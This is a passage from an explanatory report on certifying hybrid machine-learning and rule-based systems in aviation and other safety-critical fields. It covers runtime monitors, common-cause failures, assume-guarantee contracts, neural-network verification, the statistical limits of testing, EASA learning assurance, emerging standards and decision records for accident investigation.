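| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors roughly halved the number of undetected errors, but largely by rejecting 41% of all images. Results from the images they accepted were only slightly more reliable than results without the monitors, so knowing that the monitors had accepted an image would give a pilot little more reason to trust the result.

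The image-property monitor was much more useful when the researchers corrupted the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor rejected every image. The internal-signal monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. The two monitors suit different problems, so a developer who reports a single detection rate should also say which kinds of error the test included. Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

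A wrong prediction is also not always dangerous. A small error in the runway's estimated position matters less three miles out than just before touchdown. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing monitors for detecting mispredictions instead of violations of the whole system's safety requirements.

### When the controller and the monitor fail together

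Imagine a learned controller that makes 0.001 unsafe proposals an hour, or one every 1,000 hours, and a monitor that misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000. If the two fail independently, unsafe actions get through at a rate of

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 an hour,

or once every 10 million hours. Now suppose that in 1% of the cases where the controller makes an unsafe proposal, the same cause also defeats the monitor. The rate becomes

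0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.00001 an hour,

or about once every 100,000 hours. The shared cause makes unsafe actions about 100 times more frequent. Improving the monitor's ordinary miss rate would now achieve almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared cause. For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite one in a billion flight hours as commercial aviation's limit for an "extremely improbable" failure.

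Fog could cause the controller and the monitor to fail together if they use the same camera. A fault in the computer that runs them could do the same. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating system fault that crashes the monitor or the fallback controller leaves the equipment unprotected.

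Developers try to avoid shared causes of failure through *design diversity*, which means giving the monitor different sensors, algorithms or hardware. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that this reduces shared failures, whereas duplicating a component may repeat its design faults. But heavy rain can still impair both a camera and a laser scanner, and two teams can misread the same requirement. The developer therefore needs evidence that the diverse parts fail separately. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reports that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers are expected to analyse both common causes and failures that spread from one part to the other.

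Testing alone can hardly provide this evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one unsafe proposal in 10,000, an engineer would need to test it on about 30,000 unsafe proposals without a miss. If the system makes one unsafe proposal every 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours of operation. Simulation is faster, but it reveals a shared cause only if the simulator includes that cause.

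### Why a better controller can weaken the monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) gives another reason for calling the simple multiplication of failure rates "illusory". A monitor's *coverage*, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident, depends on which situations the controller creates. More training can change the mix of situations, and with it the coverage.

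In the invented example below, the monitor prevents 99% of crashes in easy situations and 50% in hard ones. Each row covers the same distance driven.

| Controller | Easy situations | Hard situations | Crashes with the monitor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 59 | 94.1% |
| After training, case A | 100 | 100 | 51 | 74.5% |
| After training, case B | 100 | 150 | 76 | 69.6% |

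In case A, the car becomes slightly safer even though the monitor's coverage falls sharply. In case B, the controller creates a quarter as many dangerous situations as before, but the car crashes more often because more of those situations are hard for the monitor.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car with a learned controller and a laser-based monitor. They saved the controller at several stages of training and drove each version through the same scenarios. They then replayed the recorded drives with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash. Improving the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, and further training could make the car less safe overall even though the controller itself became safer. The simulated car was primitive, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how often it occurs in real vehicles.

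This limits Hobbs and colleagues' claim that engineers needn't repeat their verification when the controller changes. The claim holds if a proof covers every possible proposal and the proof's model of the world is accurate. If the argument for safety relies on measured coverage, the developer has to measure it again after each retraining.

### False alarms and late handovers

A monitor that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but useless, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes. Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when real danger is rare. If the controller makes one unsafe proposal every 1,000 hours and the monitor raises one false alarm every 100 hours, operators will see ten false interventions for each justified one. Some operators will probably start to ignore the monitor or look for a way to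 switch it off.

False interventions can also cause accidents. Terrosi and colleagues mention that, in road tests, other vehicles often rear-end self-driving cars that brake hard. Their experiment left out this risk, so it may overstate the monitor's benefit.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait longer, but this leaves less time to act. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor radioed the student three times to recover, without effect. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the aircraft would have reached the ground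 in little more than three seconds.

The primary controller here was a pilot, but the same design works with a neural network. Waiting was right because pilots often dive on purpose, and recovering at 17,000 feet would have interrupted many normal manoeuvres. But waiting was acceptable only because the recovery was automatic. If the system had relied on its warnings, recovery would have depended on an unconscious pilot.

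A conscious operator also needs time to react. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the car's top speed was 50 kilometres per hour, or about 14 metres per second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it could stop in about 12 metres. An automatic fallback that starts two seconds before a crash has about 28 metres to stop the car, which is enough. If a person needed five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car would travel 69 metres before it began to slow down. A monitor that hands control to a person therefore has to predict danger much further ahead, which usually means more false alarms.

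Switching between controllers can also be unsafe. The fallback controller's guarantee covers only states in its safe set, so it may not help if the monitor switches to it too late. Rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets out design considerations for both stability and safety.

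Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning to normal control. An *unlatched* system returns as soon as the state is safe again. This keeps interventions short, but the learned controller may immediately propose the same unsafe action again. A *latched* system keeps the fallback controller active until a specified condition is met, such as a minimum distance from the obstacle.

### Explaining an intervention to the operator

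An intervention can surprise an operator who was expecting the system to do something else. Consider a remote pilot who supervises an uncrewed aircraft with a learned controller. The controller proposes a descent, and the monitor blocks it because of another aircraft. The pilot needs four pieces of information:

- **The limit reached:** the descent would have brought the aircraft within 0.8 miles of another one, and the minimum is 1 mile.
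- **The replacement:** the aircraft is circling at 3,000 feet instead of descending.
- **Who has control:** the fallback controller is flying, and the pilot doesn't have to do anything.
- **The return to normal:** the learned controller will resume when the other aircraft is 3 miles away.

The display should first show whether the pilot or the fallback controller is flying. A pilot who is wrong about this may do nothing when he needs to fly, or may work against the fallback controller. The display can give the reason for the intervention a few seconds later. An explanation was useful to the F-16 student only after the recovery.

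The condition for returning to normal is easy to leave out because it doesn't explain the intervention. But a pilot who doesn't know it can't plan the rest of the flight and may be surprised again when the aircraft leaves the circle. If a latched system needs the pilot's permission to resume, the display has to show this, or the aircraft may keep circling while the pilot waits for it to continue.

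Monitors with written rules can supply all this from their own records, but this is harder for monitors that learn what is normal from data. The image-property monitor in Dario and colleagues' experiment might accurately report that an image's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixels are, was outside the usual range, but that means little to a pilot. Dario and colleagues describe rules about a network's internal signals as similarly opaque. The designer has to connect each technical limit to something the operator can act on, such as "image too blurred to find the runway, use instruments", and test whether the connection is right. Under EASA's monitoring objectives, operators should also have procedures for such warnings.

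The pilot usually doesn't need to know why the learned controller proposed the descent, but the developer does, because frequent interventions may mean that the controller has a fault or is working outside its operational design domain.

### GURU, a recent example

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) extend the Simplex idea from a single control loop to whole engineering and operational workflows. Their company, MSBAI, developed the system they describe. Learned models propose and rank actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and the final decision rests on validated physics. To calculate the airflow around an aircraft, for example, a learned model suggests settings, rules check the quality of the grid of cells around the aircraft, and an established flow solver determines whether the calculation settles on a stable answer. If a proposal breaks a rule, the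 engine blocks it, ranks it lower, starts a fallback or refers it to a person, depending on the rule's severity.

The paper sets five requirements for AI in safety-critical operation:

1. A validated reference, such as a physics solver, makes the decision.
2. An independent check during operation covers every consequential action.
3. The system deals explicitly with uncertainty and with inputs unlike its training data.
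4. A human keeps the authority to override it.
5. Its developers document its whole life cycle.

According to the paper's abstract, nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". This is an overstatement, because the paper's sources include a proposed rule, non-binding concept papers and research articles. The paper acknowledges that these sources don't form a single certification regime.

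The developers measured the symbolic layer's contribution by switching it off. They tested how well the system's grids captured the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's skin, on 312 aircraft surfaces. The full system captured 98% of it, compared with 85% without the symbolic constraints. Switching off either of two learned components caused larger drops, of 23 and 18 percentage points, so the result supports combining the two kinds of AI rather than relying on rules alone. The developers ran the test with an earlier grid generator and have not repeated it on the current workflow.

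The current workflow reached a stable answer in 74 of 100 attempts on unfamiliar aircraft shapes, compared with under 1% for the earlier version. Replacing the grid generator had already raised the rate to 39%, and learned settings accounted for the rest. In one case, a learned model assigned 90% confidence to its settings, but the calculation failed and the solver caught the error, which shows the value of a check outside the model.

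These results measure how reliably a workflow produces usable output. The paper reports no test of whether GURU's records help operators understand its decisions, and it does not report how often the rules catch dangerous actions. Independent researchers would also need to repeat the measurements, since the developer has an interest in the outcome.

GURU's safety-critical applications are less advanced. For air traffic, the developers replayed a past re-entry of space debris with recorded flights. Of 42 selected flights, 21 crossed the predicted danger areas. The system found acceptable new routes for eight and flagged the other 13 for human review. For nuclear reactors, the physics check that would block a dangerous command is still a research target. It must run much faster than the flow solver an engineer can wait for, because a small reactor may change within milliseconds. The developers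 therefore plan to use simplified physics, and they would have to show that it remains accurate in the emergencies the check is meant for.

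## Verifying the whole system before approval

The reactor check planned for GURU would protect a reactor only if its simplified physics stayed accurate in an emergency. Every hybrid system depends on assumptions like this one, because its parts use each other's outputs. A regulator therefore needs evidence about each part and evidence that the parts work together.

### Assumptions and guarantees

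Engineers can make these connections explicit with *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They write a contract for each part in the form "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", then check that each guarantee is at least as strong as the next part's assumption. If every link holds, the last guarantee applies to the whole system, and nobody has to analyse all the parts at once.

In the air traffic example, the contracts might be:

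| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | The aircraft are within coverage | Positions are accurate to 0.1 miles |
| Network | Positions are accurate to 0.1 miles, and the flights are within the operational design domain | The predicted distance is within 1 mile of the true one |
| Solver | The predicted distance is within 1 mile of the true one | After the turn, the aircraft pass at least 5 miles apart |

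The solver can meet its contract by accepting only turns with a predicted distance of at least 6 miles. If the prediction is wrong by at most 1 mile, the true distance is at least 5 miles, and the proof is complete.

The safety argument fails at the network, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 miles and so have no upper limit. When the predicted distance is exactly 6 miles, the aircraft will pass less than 5 miles apart in about 11% of cases. The solver's proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to those cases because its assumption is false.

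A wider margin would lower the 11%, but reducing it to one case in 10,000 would require the solver to keep a predicted distance of 8 miles, which means sharper turns, longer flights and more conflicts with other traffic. The 8-mile figure also depends on the errors being normally distributed even at the extremes, where the developer has very little data.

The solver's search makes the problem worse. Suppose it tests five turns that would each leave the aircraft 4.9 miles apart. A turn passes the 6-mile test only if the network overestimates the distance by at least 1.1 miles, which has a probability of about 8.5%. If the five errors are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one unsafe turn passes. Errors for similar turns are probably related, so the true figure would be lower, but a solver that tries many options will still tend to select turns for which the network overestimates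 the distance. The developer should therefore measure the network's errors on turns that the solver selected, since errors on ordinary flights may be much smaller.

Contracts can allow for occasional failure. If the radar fails to meet its guarantee in at most 0.1% of cases and the network in at most 1%, the chain fails in at most 1.1%. This sum is valid even if the failures are related, whereas multiplying the failure rates of a controller and its monitor is valid only if they fail independently. But adding gives a weaker result, since a chain of ten parts that each fail in 1% of cases could fail in up to 10%.

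### Proofs about the rules

The rules are the easiest part to verify. Under the emergency rule from the earlier trace, an aircraft in an emergency keeps its course and the other one turns. If both aircraft declare an emergency, the rule requires each to keep its course and also to turn. Testers might never try this case, but a *model checker*, a program that examines every state a system can reach, would find the contradiction.

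Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations, and a computer can try them all. A hundred facts have more than 10³⁰, so a solver has to rule out large groups at once. Solvers can often do this because most facts don't affect a particular property. For example, the runway in use doesn't affect whether two rules conflict in an emergency.

The proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, so, like a trace, it can fail to reveal a missing rule, such as one for wake turbulence. Having different people write the rules and the properties helps, because they are less likely to forget the same thing.

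### Bounds on a network's outputs

Proofs about a neural network usually start from a range of inputs and calculate limits on the output. Take a tiny network with one input *x*, the wind strength on a scale from 0 to 2. It has two units, each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, *x* − 1), predicted distance = 5 + *a* − *b*.

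The prediction must never fall below 4.5 miles. Over the full range of *x*, *a* lies between 0 and 2, and *b* between 0 and 1. If we treat *a* and *b* as independent, the lowest possible prediction is 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 miles, which would break the requirement. But *a* is 0 only when there is no wind, and *b* is 1 only when the wind is at its strongest, so the two can't happen together.

Splitting the range at *x* = 1 makes it possible to prove the requirement. For *x* between 0 and 1, *b* is always 0, and the prediction is at least 5. For *x* between 1 and 2, *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at most 1, so the prediction is again at least 5 and the requirement holds over the whole range.

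Splitting quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If the engineer divides each of a network's five inputs into ten ranges, there are 100,000 boxes to check. With 20 inputs there are 10²⁰. Solvers such as Reluplex instead search over which units pass on a number and which output zero. Reluplex's developers worked on an early ACAS Xu system with 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 such units. A single network has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

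These are small networks by current standards. For larger ones, engineers usually have to ask narrower questions, such as whether small changes to one image can alter the network's output.

### Robustness of the network and rules together

The same idea works for systems that pass probabilities through rules. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether slight changes in brightness could stop a car from recognising that it has to brake. Bounds on the network show that, for every such change to a given image, the probability of a red light stays between 0.80 and 0.95 and the probability of a pedestrian between 0.10 and 0.30. The car stops for either. If the two are independent, the probability of "stop" is lowest when both are at their minimum:

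1 − (0.20 × 0.90) = 0.82.

If the car brakes whenever this probability is above 0.5, it will brake for every version of the image in the range. The engineer has verified the decision without having to show that each concept stays the same.

Calculating the exact limits is intractable for large sets of rules, so practical methods use bounds that are safe but may be too wide. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas et al., 2025) describes such a method and uses it to verify a safety property in a driving task. As in the wind example, a bound can be too wide because it combines the lowest probability of a red light with the lowest probability of a pedestrian, even if no single image produces both.

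Verifying that a network is robust also doesn't show that it is correct. A network with a reasoning shortcut can pass a robustness check while confusing pedestrians with red lights at every level of brightness.

### Verifying what happens over time

To establish that two aircraft will miss each other, engineers have to follow the whole loop, in which a network's advice changes the aircraft's position and the new position leads to new advice. Knowing that the network always advises a turn in a certain range of situations isn't enough.

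ACAS Xu's networks are the standard test case for this *closed-loop verification*. In a similar but invented example, two aircraft will pass each other in 20 seconds. They are now 0 to 100 feet apart vertically and must be at least 100 feet apart when they pass. The network advises the upper aircraft every 10 seconds, and a pilot who receives "climb" gains 15 to 25 feet a second.

The verification program divides the starting range in two. Between 0 and 50 feet, bounds on the network prove that the network always advises a climb, so after 10 seconds the distance is between 150 and 300 feet. The program continues from there. Between 50 and 100 feet, the bounds allow either "climb" or no advice, so the program has to follow both. If the network gives no advice either time, the aircraft could pass only 50 feet apart.

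This result may be a false alarm caused by loose bounds, so the program splits the range again, into 50 to 75 feet and 75 to 100 feet. It either proves that the network advises a climb in both ranges or eventually finds a specific situation in which the network gives no advice and the aircraft come too close. If it finds one, the developer can correct the network before anyone flies with it.

In their 2019 conference paper *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer applied this approach to networks inspired by the ACAS X family. They proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical advice were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. The proof is therefore another contract, and it depends partly on an assumption about pilots.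 If a pilot responds more slowly or climbs less steeply than the engineers assumed, the guarantee no longer applies.

ACAS Xu also shows how an explicit part can make verification easier. Werner notes that neural networks alone can't compress the ACAS X tables without loss, and describes the Safety Net, a hybrid design that saves memory and keeps the compressed data correct. One way to do this is to compare the network with every entry in the table and store the table's answer only where the two differ. This is possible because the table is finite, but it doesn't cover situations between entries or show that the table's own advice is safe.

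### How much testing can show

Where proofs are impossible, engineers have to count failures. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *r* times an hour. The probability of no failures in *n* independent hours is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

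To show a rate below 0.0000001 an hour, a developer needs

3 / 0.0000001 = 30 million hours without a failure.

A single system would need more than 3,400 years to complete the required hours of operation without a failure. A thousand control rooms running day and night would need almost three and a half years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. Commercial aviation limits its most serious failures to one in a billion hours, and verifying that limit would take 3 billion hours.

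The hours also have to be independent and typical of later use. If all thousand control rooms use the same wind forecast, one bad forecast affects all of them, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. Replaying the same recorded day 100 times provides no more evidence than replaying it once.

An excellent overall result can also provide little evidence about rare conditions. If storms make up 1% of operating time, 30 million hours include only 300,000 hours of storms. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in storms is 3/300,000, or one failure in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit for the whole system.

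Testing is much more practical for one component than for the whole system. To show with 95% confidence that the network's error exceeds 3 miles in no more than 0.1% of encounters, the developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters with no error above 3 miles. Proofs about the rules and the solver can then extend this bound to the turn the system outputs. This is an advantage of hybrid systems, because a single network that outputs "turn right 20 degrees" has no intermediate prediction for the developer to test.

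EASA's proposed third issue would also let developers gather data in "shadow operations", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. In these, a system runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. An air traffic developer could collect predictions from real traffic this way without risk to the aircraft. Shadow operations can't show how controllers would respond to the advice, or how the conflicts they resolve themselves would have ended.

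### Learning assurance

For conventional aviation software, engineers have to trace each function to a documented requirement and test that the software meets it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as the foundation of software certification. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because its individual weights don't correspond to requirements.

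EASA's substitute is learning assurance, in which the developer finds and corrects errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the component performs as required. The developer must also show that the data are correct, complete and representative.

Aviation engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the left leading down to the code and tests on the right leading back up. EASA's version has two Vs, which make a W. In the first, the developer prepares the data, trains the model and tests it. In the second, the developer turns the trained model into software for the real equipment and tests it again, because the conversion can change the results. If the equipment stores numbers less precisely, a prediction of 5.02 miles might become 4.98, and the distance rule would then report a conflict.

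The operational design domain connects the two Vs to the rest of the system. EASA distinguishes it from the *operational domain*, which describes the conditions for the whole system. The air traffic system's operational domain might be "traffic above 25,000 feet in one region". The network's operational design domain would be more detailed, with the range and distribution of speeds, winds and aircraft types. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA treats the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. Even when engineers can't show which requirement produced an output, they can show that the system was within its declared limits at the time.

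Werner proposes a five-step method for connecting the two domains: describe how people will use the system, define its operational domain, divide its functions among components, define the operational design domain of each learned component, and use that design domain to choose the network's inputs. Werner applied it to PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses networks for compression, and obtained a more detailed domain than earlier work on the same problem. The method meets only some of EASA's objectives and isn't enough for approval by itself.

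### Assurance for a knowledge base

For logic- and knowledge-based systems, the proposed third issue adds a counterpart to learning assurance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the knowledge base as taking the place of the training data. The developer has to show that the knowledge is correct and complete enough for the intended use.

In the air traffic system, this could mean recording the source of every separation rule, having a second expert review the rule, and using a solver to find contradictions. Completeness is harder to show. The developer could check that the knowledge base contains a rule for each past incident, but this finds only gaps that have already caused trouble. Engineers also have to verify the reasoning engine, which is ordinary software, so established standards should cover most of that work.

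According to the same essay, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, because there are too many possible inputs. It therefore aims to bound and manage uncertainty instead of seeking complete proof. This is a sensible goal for the network, but complete proof is often possible for a small set of rules, and a regulator should expect it there.

### The assurance case

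The assurance case brings the evidence together. At the top is a claim about the whole system, and below it are narrower claims that would together make it true. For the air traffic system, the main claim might be that a turn proposed by the system leaves the aircraft less than 5 miles apart in no more than one case in 1,000. It could rest on these claims:

- The network's error exceeds 3 miles in no more than 0.1% of the turns that the solver selects. The evidence is a test on 3,000 such turns.
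- If the error is at most 3 miles, every turn that the solver accepts is safe. The evidence is a proof.
- The software that runs in the control room behaves like the versions that the engineers tested and proved. The evidence is a comparison of their outputs.
- The flights are within the network's operational design domain. The evidence is a monitor that checks each flight.

If any of these is missing, the main claim doesn't follow. A reviewer should also check whether the claims cover the same conditions. If engineers tested the network only on cruising aircraft but proved the solver correct for all aircraft, the main claim holds only for cruising aircraft. In this list, the network alone uses up the whole allowance of one in 1,000, so any failure of the monitor or the comparison would exceed the limit.

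EASA advises authorities to ask how an applicant's evidence connects to the safety assessment, what they can review themselves, and what needs independent assessment. For a hybrid system, an authority could rerun a proof checker on the solver's proof in an afternoon. Judging whether 3,000 test encounters represent next year's traffic would be much harder, so independent experts would be more useful there.

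The proposed third issue might also let an applicant include a system's benefits in the argument. As *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains, an AI system that was shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. It could suit an air traffic tool that warns of conflicts controllers would otherwise miss, but the applicant would first have to measure that benefit.

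### What to check again after a change

Systems change after approval, and EASA includes change management in the evidence authorities should expect. In a hybrid system, how much work must be repeated depends on which part changed.

| Evidence | After a rule change | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the rules and the solver | Repeat those that the change affects | Still valid if the new network meets the same contract |
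| Bounds on the network's outputs | Still valid, but the new rule may need different ones | Repeat |
| Measurements of the network's error | Still valid, but the new rule may make other errors important | Repeat on fresh data |
| Closed-loop verification | Repeat | Repeat |
| Failure-free operating hours | Start again, unless the developer can show that the change has no effect on earlier cases | Start again |

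Suppose an authority reduces the minimum distance from 5 miles to 3. An engineer changes one number in the rule and reruns the proofs, which may take minutes. The network hasn't changed, but the test evidence for it may no longer be good enough. If the developer tested it on 1,000 encounters at around 5 miles and only 20 at around 3, the tests provide little information about the predictions that now decide whether the alarm sounds.

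Retraining the network doesn't change the rules, and the solver's proof still applies if the new network meets the old contract. Better average accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will. The typical error for all aircraft might fall from 0.8 miles to 0.7 while the error for climbing aircraft rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The developer also needs fresh test data, because if they train ten versions and keep the one with the best test score, that score will be partly due to luck.

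Developers have to retrain a purely statistical system for every change. If a single network has learned to advise turns at 5 miles, they have to train it on new examples to change that limit, then repeat all the tests. Contracts therefore save the most work in systems whose rules change often.

### Technical standards

Applicants would like a recognised standard for all of this, but the main one in aviation is late. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing it through a joint committee formed in 2019, and it is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document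 as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example use cases are due in mid-2027.

The consultation draft's title referred to products "implementing AI", but the current title refers only to machine learning. So the standard will probably help with the network in a hybrid system and offer little for a knowledge base. The group also plans a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

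Outside aviation, many industries follow IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Engineers have usually read its 2010 edition as advising against AI in safety functions. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, discusses three ways to combine AI with safety functions: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A runtime monitor with hand-written rules is an example of the second, which is the easiest to justify under existing standards because the safety function contains no AI.

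The report gives information and advice. A separate specification, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements for the same three uses. ISO/IEC registered two parts of it as new projects in May 2024, one with the requirements and one with examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes another part with guidance. Nemko Digital, a certification company, calls the specification "forthcoming". Until it appears, developers and assessors have to agree case by case on what counts as enough evidence.

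### Whether regulators need explanations at all

All the methods above can succeed without anyone understanding why the network gives a particular answer. Some researchers think this is how it should be. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. They recommended rigorous validation instead, on data from both the model's own setting and elsewhere, and warned against making explainability a requirement for AI in clinics.

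Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without knowing exactly how it relieves pain, because trials had shown that it did. The experiments with clinicians also support the argument. A biased model made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations of the model restored little or none of the lost accuracy.

The opposing argument is that a test measures performance only under the conditions tested. Vinuesa and colleagues hold that predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions requires identifying the mechanisms behind its answers. They add that models often miss extreme events because training data contain few of them. Test sets usually contain few of them too. Similarly, Military & Aerospace Electronics says that for aircraft, engineers have to establish where a model's confidence falls as well as its average accuracy.

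A well-known medical case supports this side. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 conference paper by Caruana and colleagues, describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One rule-based model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have sent away people who needed urgent treatment. Validation at other hospitals with the same practice would have confirmed the rule. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and they decided not to use a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same pattern undetected.

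Still, the case is stronger support for readable models than for explanations of unreadable ones. A feature attribution for the neural network might have shown that asthma lowered a patient's risk score, but correlated features might have hidden this. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can give a false sense of understanding and also need to be validated.

Each side is right about a different part of a hybrid system. For the network that predicts distances, Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger case. A regulator learns more from the network's measured errors on climbing aircraft than from a saliency map or a list of influential features. Explanations of the network are useful mainly for deciding what to test. If an attribution suggests that the network relies on the airline's name, an engineer can change the name in the test data and see whether the prediction changes.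 The regulator can then rely on the test result, whether or not the attribution was faithful.

Validation alone would be a poor way to check the rules. Suppose light aircraft follow heavy ones in one encounter in 50,000. A test on 10,000 encounters would probably include no such case, and the system could get a perfect score without a rule for wake turbulence. An expert reading the separation rules could notice the gap in a few minutes. Reading becomes less reliable with a large knowledge base, so the regulator has to depend more on solvers and tests.

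The connection between the network and the solver needs both explanation and testing. Testing can show how often the network's error exceeds the limit in its contract, but testers must first know that the solver depends on this limit. A regulator who saw only the system's overall accuracy would not know about this assumption. If an airline then bought aircraft that climb more steeply than any in the training data, the network's errors could exceed the limit, in which case the solver's proof would no longer apply, even though neither the rules nor the network had changed since approval.

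## Records for reconstructing a decision or an accident

If new aircraft pushed the network's errors past the limit in its contract, the errors might go unnoticed until two aircraft came too close. An investigator would then need to trace the near miss back to the network's estimate, which is possible only if the system stored that estimate.

### What an investigator has to recover

To reconstruct one decision by a hybrid system, an investigator needs:

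- The inputs as the system received them, including any that arrived late.
- The learned part's estimates and its confidence in them.
- The facts that reached the rules, which may leave out part of the estimates, such as their standard deviations.
- The rules that the system applied, and their results.
- What the monitor checked, and whether it intervened.
- What the operator saw and did, and when.
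- The versions of the model, the rules and the data, such as maps or lists of closed airspace.

A purely statistical system has no rules or facts to store, so its record is shorter. But if its advice is wrong, the investigator has fewer places in the record to look for the fault.

### EASA's objective for recording

Under objective EXP-09 in its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects the applicant to provide a way to record the data needed to explain, after an operation, how the system behaved and how it interacted with the user. The applicant should also provide a way to retrieve the data. EASA distinguishes three uses:

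| Use | Who does it | Purpose | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | The organisation that uses the system | Check that operations are safe and that safety measures work | An airline's flight data monitoring programme |
| Continuous assessment | The developer | Find departures from the expected behaviour | Inputs drifting away from those assumed in the operational design domain |
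| Accident investigation | Official safety investigators | Reconstruct the sequence of events | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders |

One recorder can serve all three. It can be separate from the AI system, which EASA often prefers. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates.

For the first two uses, the data should show the nature, time and size of each deviation, and let people follow trends. For an accident, the data should also show when cooperation between the system and its user failed. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. An aircraft needs a memory that survives a crash, and investigators need the tools and documentation to make the data readable.

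EASA suggests recording the sequence of inputs to and outputs from the "AI-based system". The 4.2-mile estimate passes from one part of the system to another, so it is neither an input nor an output of the whole system, and a developer could leave it out of the record, as they could under the EU AI Act's logging duty. EASA's suggestions for EXP-09 also don't mention the versions of the model and the rules. A developer of a hybrid system should therefore record every value that passes between its parts, along with the version of each part.

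### A record for the air traffic example

A short record of one alert might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Radar | Positions, speeds and altitudes of aircraft A and B |
| 14:02:10.3 | Network, version 7 | Horizontal distance 4.2 miles (standard deviation 0.8), vertical distance 600 feet (400) |
| 14:02:10.3 | Input monitor | Both flights within the operational design domain |
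| 14:02:10.4 | Distance rule, rule set 31 | 4.2 < 5 and 600 < 1,000, so conflict |
| 14:02:10.9 | Solver, airspace data from 13:00 | Aircraft A to turn right 20 degrees, the smallest turn that restores 5 miles |
| 14:02:11.0 | Turn monitor | Checked against three nearby aircraft, allowed |
| 14:02:11.2 | Display | Alert, both estimates and "right 20" |
| 14:02:48.0 | Controller, by radio | Tells aircraft A to turn right 10 degrees |
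| 14:04:12.0 | Radar | Aircraft pass 4.6 miles and 700 feet apart |

The aircraft passed too close because the controller halved the turn. An investigator who had only the first and last two lines of the record might simply blame the controller. The full record shows that the solver had calculated a minimum turn of 20 degrees and that the display didn't show this minimum.

The record can't show why the controller chose 10 degrees, so the investigator still has to ask the controller. If the controller was avoiding airspace that had closed at 13:30, the solver's entry shows why the solver could not have taken the closure into account, since its data dated from 13:00.

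### Tempe, 2018

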